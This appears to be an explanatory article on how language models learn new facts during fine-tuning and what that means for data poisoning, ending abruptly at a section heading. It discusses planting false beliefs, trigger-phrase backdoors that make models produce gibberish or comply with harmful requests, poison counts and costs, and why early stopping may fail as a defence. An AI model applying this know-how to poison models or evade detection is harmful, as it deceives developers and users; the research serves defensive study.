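# How readily language models learn new facts from fine-tuning, and what that implies for data poisoning

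## What does it mean to plant a fact or a behaviour in a language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on text rather than entering facts one at a time, so what it can state about capital cities or cake recipes comes from that text. Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of examples in the training data to make the model say or do something its developers never intended. A poisoner may want the model to assert a particular falsehood, or to misbehave in a way unrelated to facts, for instance to stop working properly when a certain phrase appears. Whether the falsehood is harder to plant than the misbehaviour depends on how models learn facts.

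### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model does most of its learning in pre-training, on an enormous collection of documents. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The procedure does not mark any sentence as factual or true. For a model, holding a fact amounts to little more than giving certain tokens a high probability in the relevant contexts. After training on enough text in which "Paris" follows "the capital of France is", for example, the model gives "Paris" a high probability there and in many related contexts.

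Two further kinds of training can follow. Continued pre-training repeats the same calculation on more plain documents. Supervised fine-tuning uses example prompts paired with the answers the model should give, and usually adjusts the parameters to predict only the answer tokens. Developers use it to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, concluded that models acquire facts mostly in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts more efficiently.

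Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so many people fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. This method keeps the original parameters fixed and adds a correction to a large table of numbers *W* in the model. The correction is the product *BA* of two thin tables, and training changes only *B* and *A*. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers, while thin tables of width 64 (the "rank") hold about one million between them. Adapters can be trained on documents as well as on prompts and answers. Gekhman and colleagues point to earlier evidence that adapters disturb a model's other abilities less than full fine-tuning does, but also teach it less of the target material.

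An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. An exposure is one instance of training on a text that states the fact in question. The two numbers can easily differ, so a figure for how fast a model learns means little unless we know which one it uses. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on 6,142 questions for up to 50 epochs, which gave each fact up to 50 exposures, all in the same words. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, typically trained for a single epoch, but on 40,000 machine-written documents that all supported one false claim. This gave the claim tens of thousands of exposures, in widely varying words. Their method is called synthetic document fine-tuning, although it uses the same computation as continued pre-training.

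### Who does the poisoning

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of poisoning by who the attacker is. In data poisoning, an outsider slips examples into data that somebody else trains on. The review uses "model poisoning" for attacks by a publisher who trains the model and then gives it to users.

An outsider does not choose the rest of the data, the number of epochs or the size of the adjustments, so the poison has to survive whatever the developer does. Outsiders can sometimes get material into the training data cheaply. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have given them control of 0.01% of either of two large collections of captioned images. For $1,000 they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79%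 of the images in each of the ten collections they examined. Six of the ten have since adopted the integrity checks that the researchers recommended, and the figures are for images rather than false sentences, but they do suggest how small a share of the data an outsider can control. Fine-tuning data offers another way in, because developers often gather it from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also consider that route in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, but note that researchers have studied its feasibility less closely.

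An outsider's chance of success depends mostly on how many poisoned examples the attack needs. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data, and the poison share is their fraction of that data. Earlier work on pre-training assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens. A 0.1% share of that data would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length they used. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would require ten times as many poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues argue that, for the behaviours they planted, success depends on the count instead. If so, larger training sets help the attacker, who can hide the same number of documents among more text.

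A publisher faces few of these difficulties. Whoever runs the training can fill half the data with poison, repeat it for as many epochs as necessary, change the training objective, test the result and start again if it isn't good enough. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating their 40,000 documents at about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one. An attack that needs that many documents may therefore be trivial for a publisher, even if an outsider would have no hope of carrying it out. But the publisher also needs people to choose the model, so it must perform well at everything else.

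Experimental conditions do not always match those a particular attacker would face. Slocum and colleagues, who study implanted facts as a possible tool for AI safety, made their documents half of the training mix, as a publisher could. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which a real outsider may not know.

### A fixed answer, a planted belief, a planted behaviour

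Slocum and colleagues used the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F as one of their test cases (the usual temperature is 350°F). A poisoner with modest aims would be satisfied if the model replied "450°F" whenever a user asked for the right oven temperature. This is a fixed answer, meaning a false statement that the model repeats when asked directly but does not use elsewhere. The same model might still write 350°F in a recipe.

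A model with a planted belief uses it even when the prompt doesn't mention the claim. Slocum and colleagues asked their models to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. A model with the planted belief writes oven software that relies on 450°F. It also maintains the claim when challenged. In one test, the researchers told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

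"Belief" here means this pattern of output, and using the word doesn't require a view on whether a model has convictions. Slocum and colleagues also examine whether the model's internal activations for the false claim resemble those for true statements, but the owner of the oven has reason to care about the output.

A model can use a planted fact widely and still reject it when challenged. One of the researchers' models applied a false law of gravity when it solved physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to critique a text that asserted it. Planting a belief also takes different training text from planting a fixed answer. With the number of texts held constant, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on tests of wider use. An estimate of what a poisoner must supply to make a model repeat a claim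 is therefore a poor guide to what it takes to make the model rely on that claim.

A planted behaviour need not involve any falsehood. The poisoned model gives the correct temperature and writes sound oven software until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and then it produces gibberish. The phrase is the trigger, and security researchers call the arrangement a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted this behaviour, as well as backdoors that made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. A tester who does not know the phrase has no reason to type it, and so is likely to miss the fault. Some planted behaviours need no special phrase. Fendley and colleagues include attacks in which ordinary, unaltered prompts of a chosen kind trigger the behaviour.

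That last possibility blurs the line between a fixed answer and a planted behaviour. Replying "450°F" to questions about cakes is also a way of responding, with the question as its trigger. The difference is that the model already has an answer to the cake question, which ordinary recipes keep reinforcing, but has no settled response to a nonsense phrase. A poisoner who wants only a fixed answer might therefore need as much poisoned data as a behaviour requires, plus enough to displace the old answer. How much more that takes has yet to be measured.

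Researchers usually measure reliability by the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model does what the poisoner wanted. This is easy to count when the planted behaviour is a switch into German. The rate for a false claim depends heavily on the choice of prompts, since a model could answer 450°F to nearly every direct question and still write 350°F in most of its oven code. Success rates for a claim and a behaviour are therefore comparable only if the model has to do similar things in both tests.

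### Unknown facts and contested claims

A fact is unknown to a model if the model never states it correctly before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by asking each question after ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they collected the model's top-ranked answer and sixteen random samples, giving 170 answers in all, and they counted the fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. For example, when asked for the location of a place called Benedict, the model gave answers including Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but the recorded answer was Hubbard County. About 36% of the questions in their collection were unknown to the model by this standard.

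Teaching the model where Benedict is fills a gap. A contested claim is a false claim that contradicts something the model has already learned or that still appears in its training data. Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the difference with Barack Obama's birthplace. A model may have learned his name but not his birthplace, in which case "Honolulu" is new to it. If it already answers "Honolulu", then training it on "London" revises an old fact. They wanted to study only the addition of new facts, so they excluded invented facts and used true ones that the model had not learned. Their evidence on how slowly models learn therefore comes from true facts, not the false ones a poisoner would plant.

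False claims vary in how much they conflict with what a model has already learned. Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 of them into four groups. At the easy end are events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text stops. No training text contradicts the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, so in this respect it is much like an unknown fact. A false report about a golfer's decision in 2022 contradicts some news coverage. The claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air sounds technical enough to be plausible but conflicts with what the model has learned about the world, and an inverse-cube law of gravity conflicts with basic physics. The cake claim also conflicts with training text, since many recipes say 350°F.

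An outsider's false documents are in the same collection as the true ones, so the model keeps learning from both. A publisher can leave the true documents out and then has to overcome only what the model learned earlier.

### The argument from slow learning

Why might one expect a false claim to be the harder thing to plant? The case begins with the 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that models learn unknown facts slowly in fine-tuning, and it can take this form:

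1. In supervised fine-tuning a model learns unknown facts slowly, over many exposures.
2. As it learns them it begins to hallucinate, in the narrow sense that it gives wrong answers to questions it could answer from its earlier knowledge.
3. A false claim is at best an unknown fact. If it is contested, training must also overcome what the model has already learned.
4. A planted behaviour requires no new fact, only a new way of responding, and fine-tuning teaches ways of responding quickly.
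5. So a false claim should need more poisoned examples than a behaviour does, should take hold less reliably, and should leave damage that ordinary testing can reveal.

The premises have some support. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same damage to earlier knowledge in two other model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Their models also learned the question-and-answer format within an epoch or two, before they had learned the unknown facts. As evidence that models quickly learn to respond in new ways, Gekhman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a thousand good examples were enough to produce a competitive assistant.

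The conclusion does not follow straightforwardly from these premises. A fact that takes twenty exposures to learn is slow by the standards of fine-tuning, but a poisoner may need only twenty documents to provide them. The damage appeared when models learned thousands of unknown facts together (Kaplan and colleagues used 8,000), whereas a poisoner may want to plant only one claim, whose side effects could be too small for anyone to notice. The slow learning occurred with short questions and answers, and Gekhman and colleagues left continued pre-training on documents to future work. The most serious problem is that their experiments compare unknown facts with known ones, while the conclusion compares a claim with a behaviour. A model could learn unknown facts far more slowly than known ones and still learn a single false claim about as fast as it learns to produce gibberish in response to a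 trigger.

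## How slowly do models learn facts they did not know?

The evidence that fine-tuning teaches new facts slowly comes mainly from experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in 2024. They were testing a conjecture about hallucination that several researchers had proposed. Human annotators or other language models write the answers in a fine-tuning dataset, and some of these answers contain facts that the model never learned in pre-training. Training on such an answer may teach the model the fact, but it may also teach it the habit of giving answers that its earlier training doesn't support.

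To find out, the researchers needed to know which facts the model already had. They also needed datasets that were as similar as possible except in their share of new facts.

### Sorting facts by what the model can already answer

The questions came from EntityQuestions, which turns facts from the public database Wikidata into short questions. Wikidata stores each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. For example, (Paris, located in, France) becomes "Where is Paris located?" The test is "closed-book", meaning the model has to rely on what it learned earlier, without seeing a document that contains the answer.

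Gekhman and colleagues put solved examples before each question because the model, PaLM 2-S, had been pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions, and might not have given a usable answer to a question on its own. The examples always concerned the same relation as the question. Before asking what kind of work Ron Konopka does, for instance, the researchers showed the model the occupations of four other people, including a film director and a philosopher. They used ten sets of examples because the choice of examples affected the answer.

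Of the 170 answers to each question, 10 were greedy, meaning the model took the most probable token at every step. The other 160 were sampled, meaning it drew each token at random from the forty most probable, with more weight on the likelier ones, so less probable answers could also appear. The researchers calculated the fraction of correct answers, P<sub>Correct</sub>, separately for greedy and sampled answers, and used these fractions to put each question in one of four categories. They named the procedure SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge.

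| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | "Who founded Science of Mind?" The greedy answer is always Ernest Holmes, which is right. |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The greedy answer is Belmopan with some prompts and Punta Gorda, the right answer, with others. |
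| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?" The greedy answers include film director and actor, but "journalist", the right answer, turns up among the samples. |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | "Where is Benedict located?" Hubbard County never appears. |

In the whole collection, 24% of the questions were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. "Known" on its own refers to the first three categories together.

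A question counts as Unknown only if none of the model's 170 answers is correct. However, the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the recorded one exactly, so some facts the model knew could have been labelled Unknown. They read 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, while the other ten were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the record. The model's performance on Unknown test questions after fine-tuning is a better check. If the model really lacked these facts, training on other facts should not have enabled it to state them, and it never answered more than 3.2% of the questions correctly.

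In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used SliCK to sort 169,164 questions for two other models, both open. They found 42% of the questions Unknown to Qwen2-7B and 40% Unknown to LLaMA3-8B. They then fine-tuned each model on MaybeKnown questions only. Afterwards, about 3% of the facts that had been Unknown to Qwen2-7B, and 8% of those Unknown to LLaMA3-8B, tested as MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, although none of them was in the training data. Chance explains some of this, because the same model gives somewhat different results when tested twice. But a few of the "unknown" facts were probably already in the models and just hard to elicit.

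### Training on a controlled share of new facts

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions each, covering twelve relations such as birthplace, spouse, record label and capital city. They varied the share of Unknown questions from none to all but kept the proportions of the twelve relations constant, so that datasets with more new facts would not also have, for example, more questions about spouses.

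The researchers trained on each dataset for 50 epochs. Each update used a batch of 128 questions, so there were about 48 updates per epoch and 2,400 in all. After each epoch they measured accuracy on a separate development set. Early stopping keeps the model from the epoch with the highest accuracy on that set, which came after 5 to 10 epochs. By the end of training, the model answered every training question correctly, whatever the share of Unknown facts.

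The test set had 10,481 questions, and the researchers made sure that none of their subjects or objects occurred in the training data. The model therefore had to answer from what it had learned in pre-training. If one model scores worse than another on this test, it is failing on questions that PaLM 2-S could previously answer, so the researchers could use test accuracy to measure hallucination. Even the best models scored only in the low forties because a third of the test questions were Unknown.

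For every mixture, the model at the early-stopping point answered most of the Known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As training went on, it gradually learned to answer the Unknown questions too, and accuracy on the development set fell. The researchers reached the same conclusions with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

They also trained on datasets each drawn from a single category, and on one with the natural mix of all four. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at early stopping and after 50 epochs.

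| Training questions | Whole test set | HighlyKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 |

When a model learned only Unknown facts, its accuracy on the 2,464 HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. That is about 980 more wrong answers to questions that PaLM 2-S had answered correctly with every set of solved examples. Long training was not harmful in itself, since the models trained on HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown questions lost almost no accuracy between early stopping and the fiftieth epoch.

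With early stopping, the model trained only on Unknown questions, which it could not answer, still got 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions right without any solved examples in the prompt. It had evidently learned how to respond to this sort of question well before it learned the answers in its training data. This fits the premise that fine-tuning teaches ways of responding faster than it teaches facts, although answering trivia questions is a much more familiar task for a language model than, for example, producing gibberish on cue.

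New facts do little harm until the model learns them. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown questions from a mixed dataset and trained on the rest, accuracy at early stopping hardly changed. After 50 epochs, training with the Unknown questions gave clearly worse results, and the gap grew with their share of the dataset. The researchers also tried keeping the Unknown questions but replacing the answers with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer over 40% of the test questions, and its accuracy on the others was 61.8% both at early stopping and after 50 epochs. So the damage seems to come much more from learning the new answers than from seeing unfamiliar subjects.

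### Putting a number on the damage

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relation between learning and damage in a linear regression. After every epoch, for every mixture, they recorded the test accuracy and the number of Known and Unknown training questions the model had fitted. The best-fitting equation was

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

where *k* is the number of Known questions fitted, divided by the size of the whole dataset, and *u* is the same fraction for Unknown questions. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (*R*² = 0.86). Fitting a Known question helps about as much as fitting an Unknown one hurts.

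If a dataset is half Known and half Unknown, a model that has fitted 90% of the Known half and 10% of the Unknown half has a *k* of 0.45 and a *u* of 0.05. Its predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4, or about 39.8%. Once the model has fitted everything, *k* and *u* are both 0.5, and the predicted accuracy falls to 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. Fitting the rest of the Unknown half lowers the prediction by about 3.7 points, while fitting the rest of the Known half raises it by only about 0.4.

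On a half-and-half dataset, the researchers measured accuracies of 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The equation estimates the change in accuracy better than the level. It predicts a decline of 3.4 points, against the measured 4.2, but both of its predicted accuracies are too low. The highest accuracy it can give for this dataset is 40.6%, for a model that has fitted every Known question and no Unknown one. The equation is also a correlation, and *u* rises with the length of training, so it takes the runs without Unknown questions to show whether new facts or long training did the damage.

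A poisoner might be interested in a much smaller value of *u*. One Unknown fact in a dataset of 6,142 lowers the predicted accuracy by 8.3 ÷ 6,142, or a little over a thousandth of a percentage point. A hundred such facts would lower it by about 0.14 points, or 14 questions in a test of more than ten thousand, which few developers would notice. The estimate assumes that the harm is still proportional to the number of new facts at this scale, which later work gives some reason to doubt. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that even a few unknown facts could do severe damage if they were the only training examples of their type, for instance the only ones about where people went to university. A single false claim on a subject absent from the rest of the fine-tuning data might therefore have a larger side effect than the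 equation predicts, though none of these experiments tested that case.

Learning new facts, such as where an unfamiliar place is located, also made the models less accurate on relations that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues had set aside seven such relations, including who founded an organisation and who wrote a book, and tested the models on 5,848 questions about them. The regression gave 36.2 + 3.2*k* − 3.0*u*, so each new fact reduced accuracy a little over a third as much as it did on the original relations. The greatest loss was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the original relations.

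### What "slowly" means for a poisoner

"Slowly" in these experiments means more slowly than the model fits facts it already has. A Known question requires little learning because the answer is already among those the model tends to give. A poisoner needs to know the absolute number of times the model must see a new fact to learn it. In the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, that number is at most 50, since the model had fitted every fact by then.

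Dang and colleagues give a lower figure. They invented people with names like Darreus Hsiao, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, so these facts could not have appeared in the pre-training data. They made some of the biographies known to Qwen2.5-1.5B through continued pre-training and held back the rest as unknown, then fine-tuned the model on questions about both. After three epochs it correctly answered over 95% of the known training questions and about 50% of the unknown ones, so about half of the new facts had needed no more than about three exposures each. After twenty epochs it was above 95% on the unknown questions as well. Part of the speed could be due to the different model or the smaller batch size (32 questions instead of 128), which gives four times as many updates for the same amount of data.

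An outsider could repeat a claim within a single epoch by putting it into several examples. Neither group tested whether twenty exposures in one epoch teach as much as one exposure in each of twenty epochs, so the number of epochs needed to learn a fact is only a rough guide to the number of poisoned examples needed to teach it.

Early stopping may not be a reliable defence against poisoning. A developer who had stopped when accuracy on ordinary questions peaked would have kept a model that had learned few of the new facts in the data, but the model may learn a claim that appears twenty times per epoch long before that peak. Gekhman and colleagues also caution that early stopping may work less well on a dataset that combines many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. Many developers instead train for a fixed number of epochs. Dang and colleagues describe one, three and five as typical,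 and in their experiments accuracy had already fallen after one. When they replaced all the training questions of one type with questions about facts the model did not know, a single epoch cut accuracy on known questions of that type by about half, relative to a model trained only on known facts.

Facts learned in those exposures may not be very useful to a poisoner. Gekhman and colleagues counted a fact as fitted when the model correctly answered the same question it had trained on, and did not test whether it could use the fact elsewhere. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this with five models that OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune. After 30 epochs, the three OpenAI models repeated the answers about new facts almost perfectly, but the average accuracy of all five models on altered questions was 37%. The Gemini models lowered this average because they barely learned even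 the original answers. The OpenAI models handled simple rewordings of questions about the news fairly well, but did badly when they had to draw an inference. For example, a model that has learned that an invented person weighs 189 pounds should be able to say whether that person weighs more than 150, but the best improvement on such questions was from 38% to 45%.

More repetition does not necessarily help a model recall a fact when the prompt takes a different form. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model on statements about invented capitals until it could complete them almost without error. Even after four times as much training, it never gave the capital when the prompt had the form of a list entry. The exposure counts above are therefore estimates for learning a fixed answer, perhaps to only one wording of the question.

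### True facts and false ones

Gekhman and colleagues used only true facts because a false statement about a familiar subject may revise an old fact instead of adding a new one. Using invented subjects would also have avoided this problem, and the researchers would not have needed more than 15 million answers to establish what the model already knew. But in practice, most facts that are new to a model concern subjects it has already seen, so invented subjects would have represented only a small share of cases.

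They had reason to exclude false claims about real people, products and places, but a poisoner will usually want to make such claims. For *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025), Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues trained models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more, which either concerned invented subjects or contradicted something the model had learned. With full fine-tuning, the contradicting facts took twice as many epochs to learn as the facts about invented subjects. With low-rank adapters and the same settings for both, the models learned the contradicting facts less well. Training on the contradicting facts also made the models forget far more of the unrelated facts from the first round.

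These were GPT-2 and GPT-J models, small and old by current standards, so the factor of two may not carry over. If it did, a claim that took twenty exposures to learn when it was simply new would take forty when it contradicted what the model had already learned, which is hardly a prohibitive increase. Contradictory claims may also last longer once learned. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that false facts in conflict with common knowledge survived tens of thousands of further training updates, and lasted better than mundane ones. But a model can state a falsehood and still retain the correct answer. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that models fine-tuned on wrong answers gave such answers freely while still preferring the right ones in multiple-choice tests, and that they could become broadly misaligned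 as a result.

The 2024 experiments have other limits. They used only PaLM 2-S, although Kaplan and colleagues later reproduced the pattern on Qwen and Llama models, so it is probably not specific to that model. The answers were a few words long, which made them easy to mark, and the researchers left longer texts for future work. They also fine-tuned on trivia questions alone, because examples of other tasks might have introduced new facts that they could not control. An outsider's poisoned examples would more likely be mixed with requests for summaries, code and advice, and the experiments did not measure how many exposures a new fact needs in such a mix.

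## Why does learning new facts make a model forget old ones?

A model that learns thousands of new facts in fine-tuning starts to give wrong answers to questions it could answer before. If the number of new facts causes these errors, a poisoner who plants a single false claim should cause almost none. If similarity between new and old facts causes them, even one claim could disrupt the model's recall of the facts most like it.

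### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations. In the behavioural one, which is much like the conjecture Gekhman and colleagues were testing, the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer, and this habit of guessing spreads to other questions. If this is right, the subject of the new facts should not matter, as long as the model did not already know them.

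Another explanation is limited capacity. A model has a fixed number of parameters and can store only so many facts, so new facts eventually displace old ones. If this is the cause, forgetting should affect facts of every kind and grow with the number of new facts.

The remaining explanation is interference. A model represents similar subjects in similar ways, so training it on one subject also changes its answers about others like it. If this is right, new facts should do the most damage to old facts about similar subjects, and facts about subjects unlike any the model has encountered should do little harm, however many there are.

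The researchers first reproduced the forgetting in Qwen 2.5-1.5B. They trained it on 8,000 questions it already answered reliably and 8,000 it never answered correctly, and tested it on other questions it had answered reliably before training. Accuracy on these held-out questions peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy remained stable and ended at about 96%. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, showed the same pattern but lost only 11 to 12 points.

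### Names like Bergadena

All three explanations are consistent with these results. To distinguish between them, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and varied only their names. Some names combined fragments of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place a real country at random and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to name each place's country. They used between a thousand and a million new facts, and the model learned all of them in every case.

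Fine-tuning on a million facts about places with realistic names reduced accuracy on held-out questions by 39 points. When random identifiers replaced the place names, the loss was at most 4 points, even at a million facts. Changing the answers from real countries to invented names or random labels made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with realistic place names and by about 4 with random identifiers.

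The researchers also made names that were only partly realistic, by replacing one or two of the fragments with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Forgetting increased with similarity:

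| Names of the new places | Average similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, with two fragments replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, with one fragment replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, at least for models and datasets of this size. If the model had been running out of room, storing a million new facts should have made it forget many old ones, whatever names the new facts contained.

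The evidence against the behavioural explanation is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a model would have picked up a general habit of guessing equally from realistic names and random identifiers. But a model might learn to guess only when a question contains something that looks like a place name, which a random identifier does not. Training on realistic names would then cause more errors about real cities, as the researchers found.

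Measurements of the model's internal representations give some further support to the interference explanation. During the first epoch, the representations of held-out places shifted by about 5% (measured as one minus cosine similarity), whether the new places had random identifiers or realistic names. After that, the shift stayed at about 5% with random identifiers but grew to about 11% with realistic names. So learning about a place with a realistic name, such as Bergadena, seems to move the model's representations of real places, although this doesn't prove that the movement causes the wrong answers. These tests used only the smallest model and one kind of fact, the country a place is in.

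### How one fact can overwrite another

To explain why similarity should matter, Kaplan and colleagues describe factual recall as an associative memory, in which similar cues retrieve similar contents. Each subject *x* has a vector *k*<sub>x</sub>, its key, and each possible answer *y* has a vector *u*<sub>y</sub>. One table of numbers, *W*, stores all the facts together. The score of answer *y* for subject *x* is

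*s*<sub>y</sub>(*x*) = *u*<sub>y</sub> · *W* *k*<sub>x</sub>

and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model that a new subject *n* has the answer *a*. To a first approximation, one training step changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject *o* by

*η* [*u*<sub>y</sub> · (*u*<sub>a</sub> − *ū*)] × (*k*<sub>n</sub> · *k*<sub>o</sub>)

where *η* is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The part in square brackets depends only on the answers. The last part is the overlap between the two subjects' keys, and it determines how much of the change reaches the old subject.

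Suppose, with made-up numbers, that for Milan the model gives Italy a score of 2.0 and Greece 1.5. Training it to place Bergadena in Greece raises Greece's score by 1 relative to Italy's for questions about Bergadena. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.8, the same step also raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.8 relative to Italy's. Greece now leads by 0.3, and the model puts Milan in Greece. If the new place instead has a random identifier whose key overlaps with Milan's by only 0.1, Italy still leads by 0.4.

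With many new facts, the changes push in different directions and partly cancel. Their typical size grows with the square root of *S*, the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old subject. The chance of forgetting depends on the ratio

*m* / (*η* √(*S*/*d*))

where *m* is the right answer's original lead over its nearest rival and *d* is the number of dimensions in a key. The smaller the ratio, the likelier the model is to forget the fact.

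Facts with a narrow lead should therefore be the most vulnerable. This fits the results for facts that the models originally got right with some prompts but not others. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on these facts fell 21 points, from about 64% to 43%, compared with a fall of 13 points on facts it had answered reliably. The larger models lost 18 to 19 points on the facts they had answered inconsistently.

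But the formula predicts the wrong result if we use the measured similarities as the overlaps. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers have an *S* of at least 200,000. Ten thousand realistic names can have an *S* of no more than 10,000, because no squared overlap exceeds 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with about 10 for the realistic names. Either raw similarity overstates the overlap that matters, or the theory leaves something out. Kaplan and colleagues offer the theory as a qualitative account that predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, but not how much.

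### Two ways to prevent the forgetting

If learning new facts causes forgetting, one remedy is to stop the model from learning them. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Earlier research suggested that the feed-forward parts store much of a model's factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention parameters, the model still learned to answer in the required format but learned only 1% of the unknown facts, and it kept 93.1% accuracy on held-out questions. Updating only the feed-forward parameters gave nearly the same result as ordinary fine-tuning.

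A developer who wants the model to learn the new facts can use self-distillation to limit forgetting. The researchers first trained the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy. They then continued training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities on the training examples moved away from those of the saved copy. In their tests, a stronger penalty slowed learning of the new facts, and a weaker one allowed more forgetting. At the strength they chose, the model learned the new facts almost as well as in ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on held-out questions ended about 2 points below the 93% peak.

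| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| All parameters, known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward parameters only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention parameters only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Low-rank adapters, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Kaplan and colleagues write in an appendix that updating all the attention parameters does not prevent forgetting, and that updates must be limited to a single component of attention. Their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model contradict this, so the remedy needs checking on other models.

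Low-rank adapters still left the model about ten points below its peak, and penalties on changes to the parameters were no better. Forgetting seems to depend on which outputs change rather than on how far the parameters move. In a test with 10,000 realistic invented places, the researchers applied the self-distillation penalty only to the 76 tokens that the saved copy considered most probable at each position. This limited forgetting to about 3 points. With 76 tokens chosen at random, forgetting was about 10 points, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The probable tokens include the rival answers, such as Greece for Milan, so this result also fits the interference account.

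Forgetting was milder with more realistic data. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts rose from 82% to 87%, then fell to 79.5%. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training, a difference of about two answers on the 229-question test.

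### Overconfidence before fine-tuning

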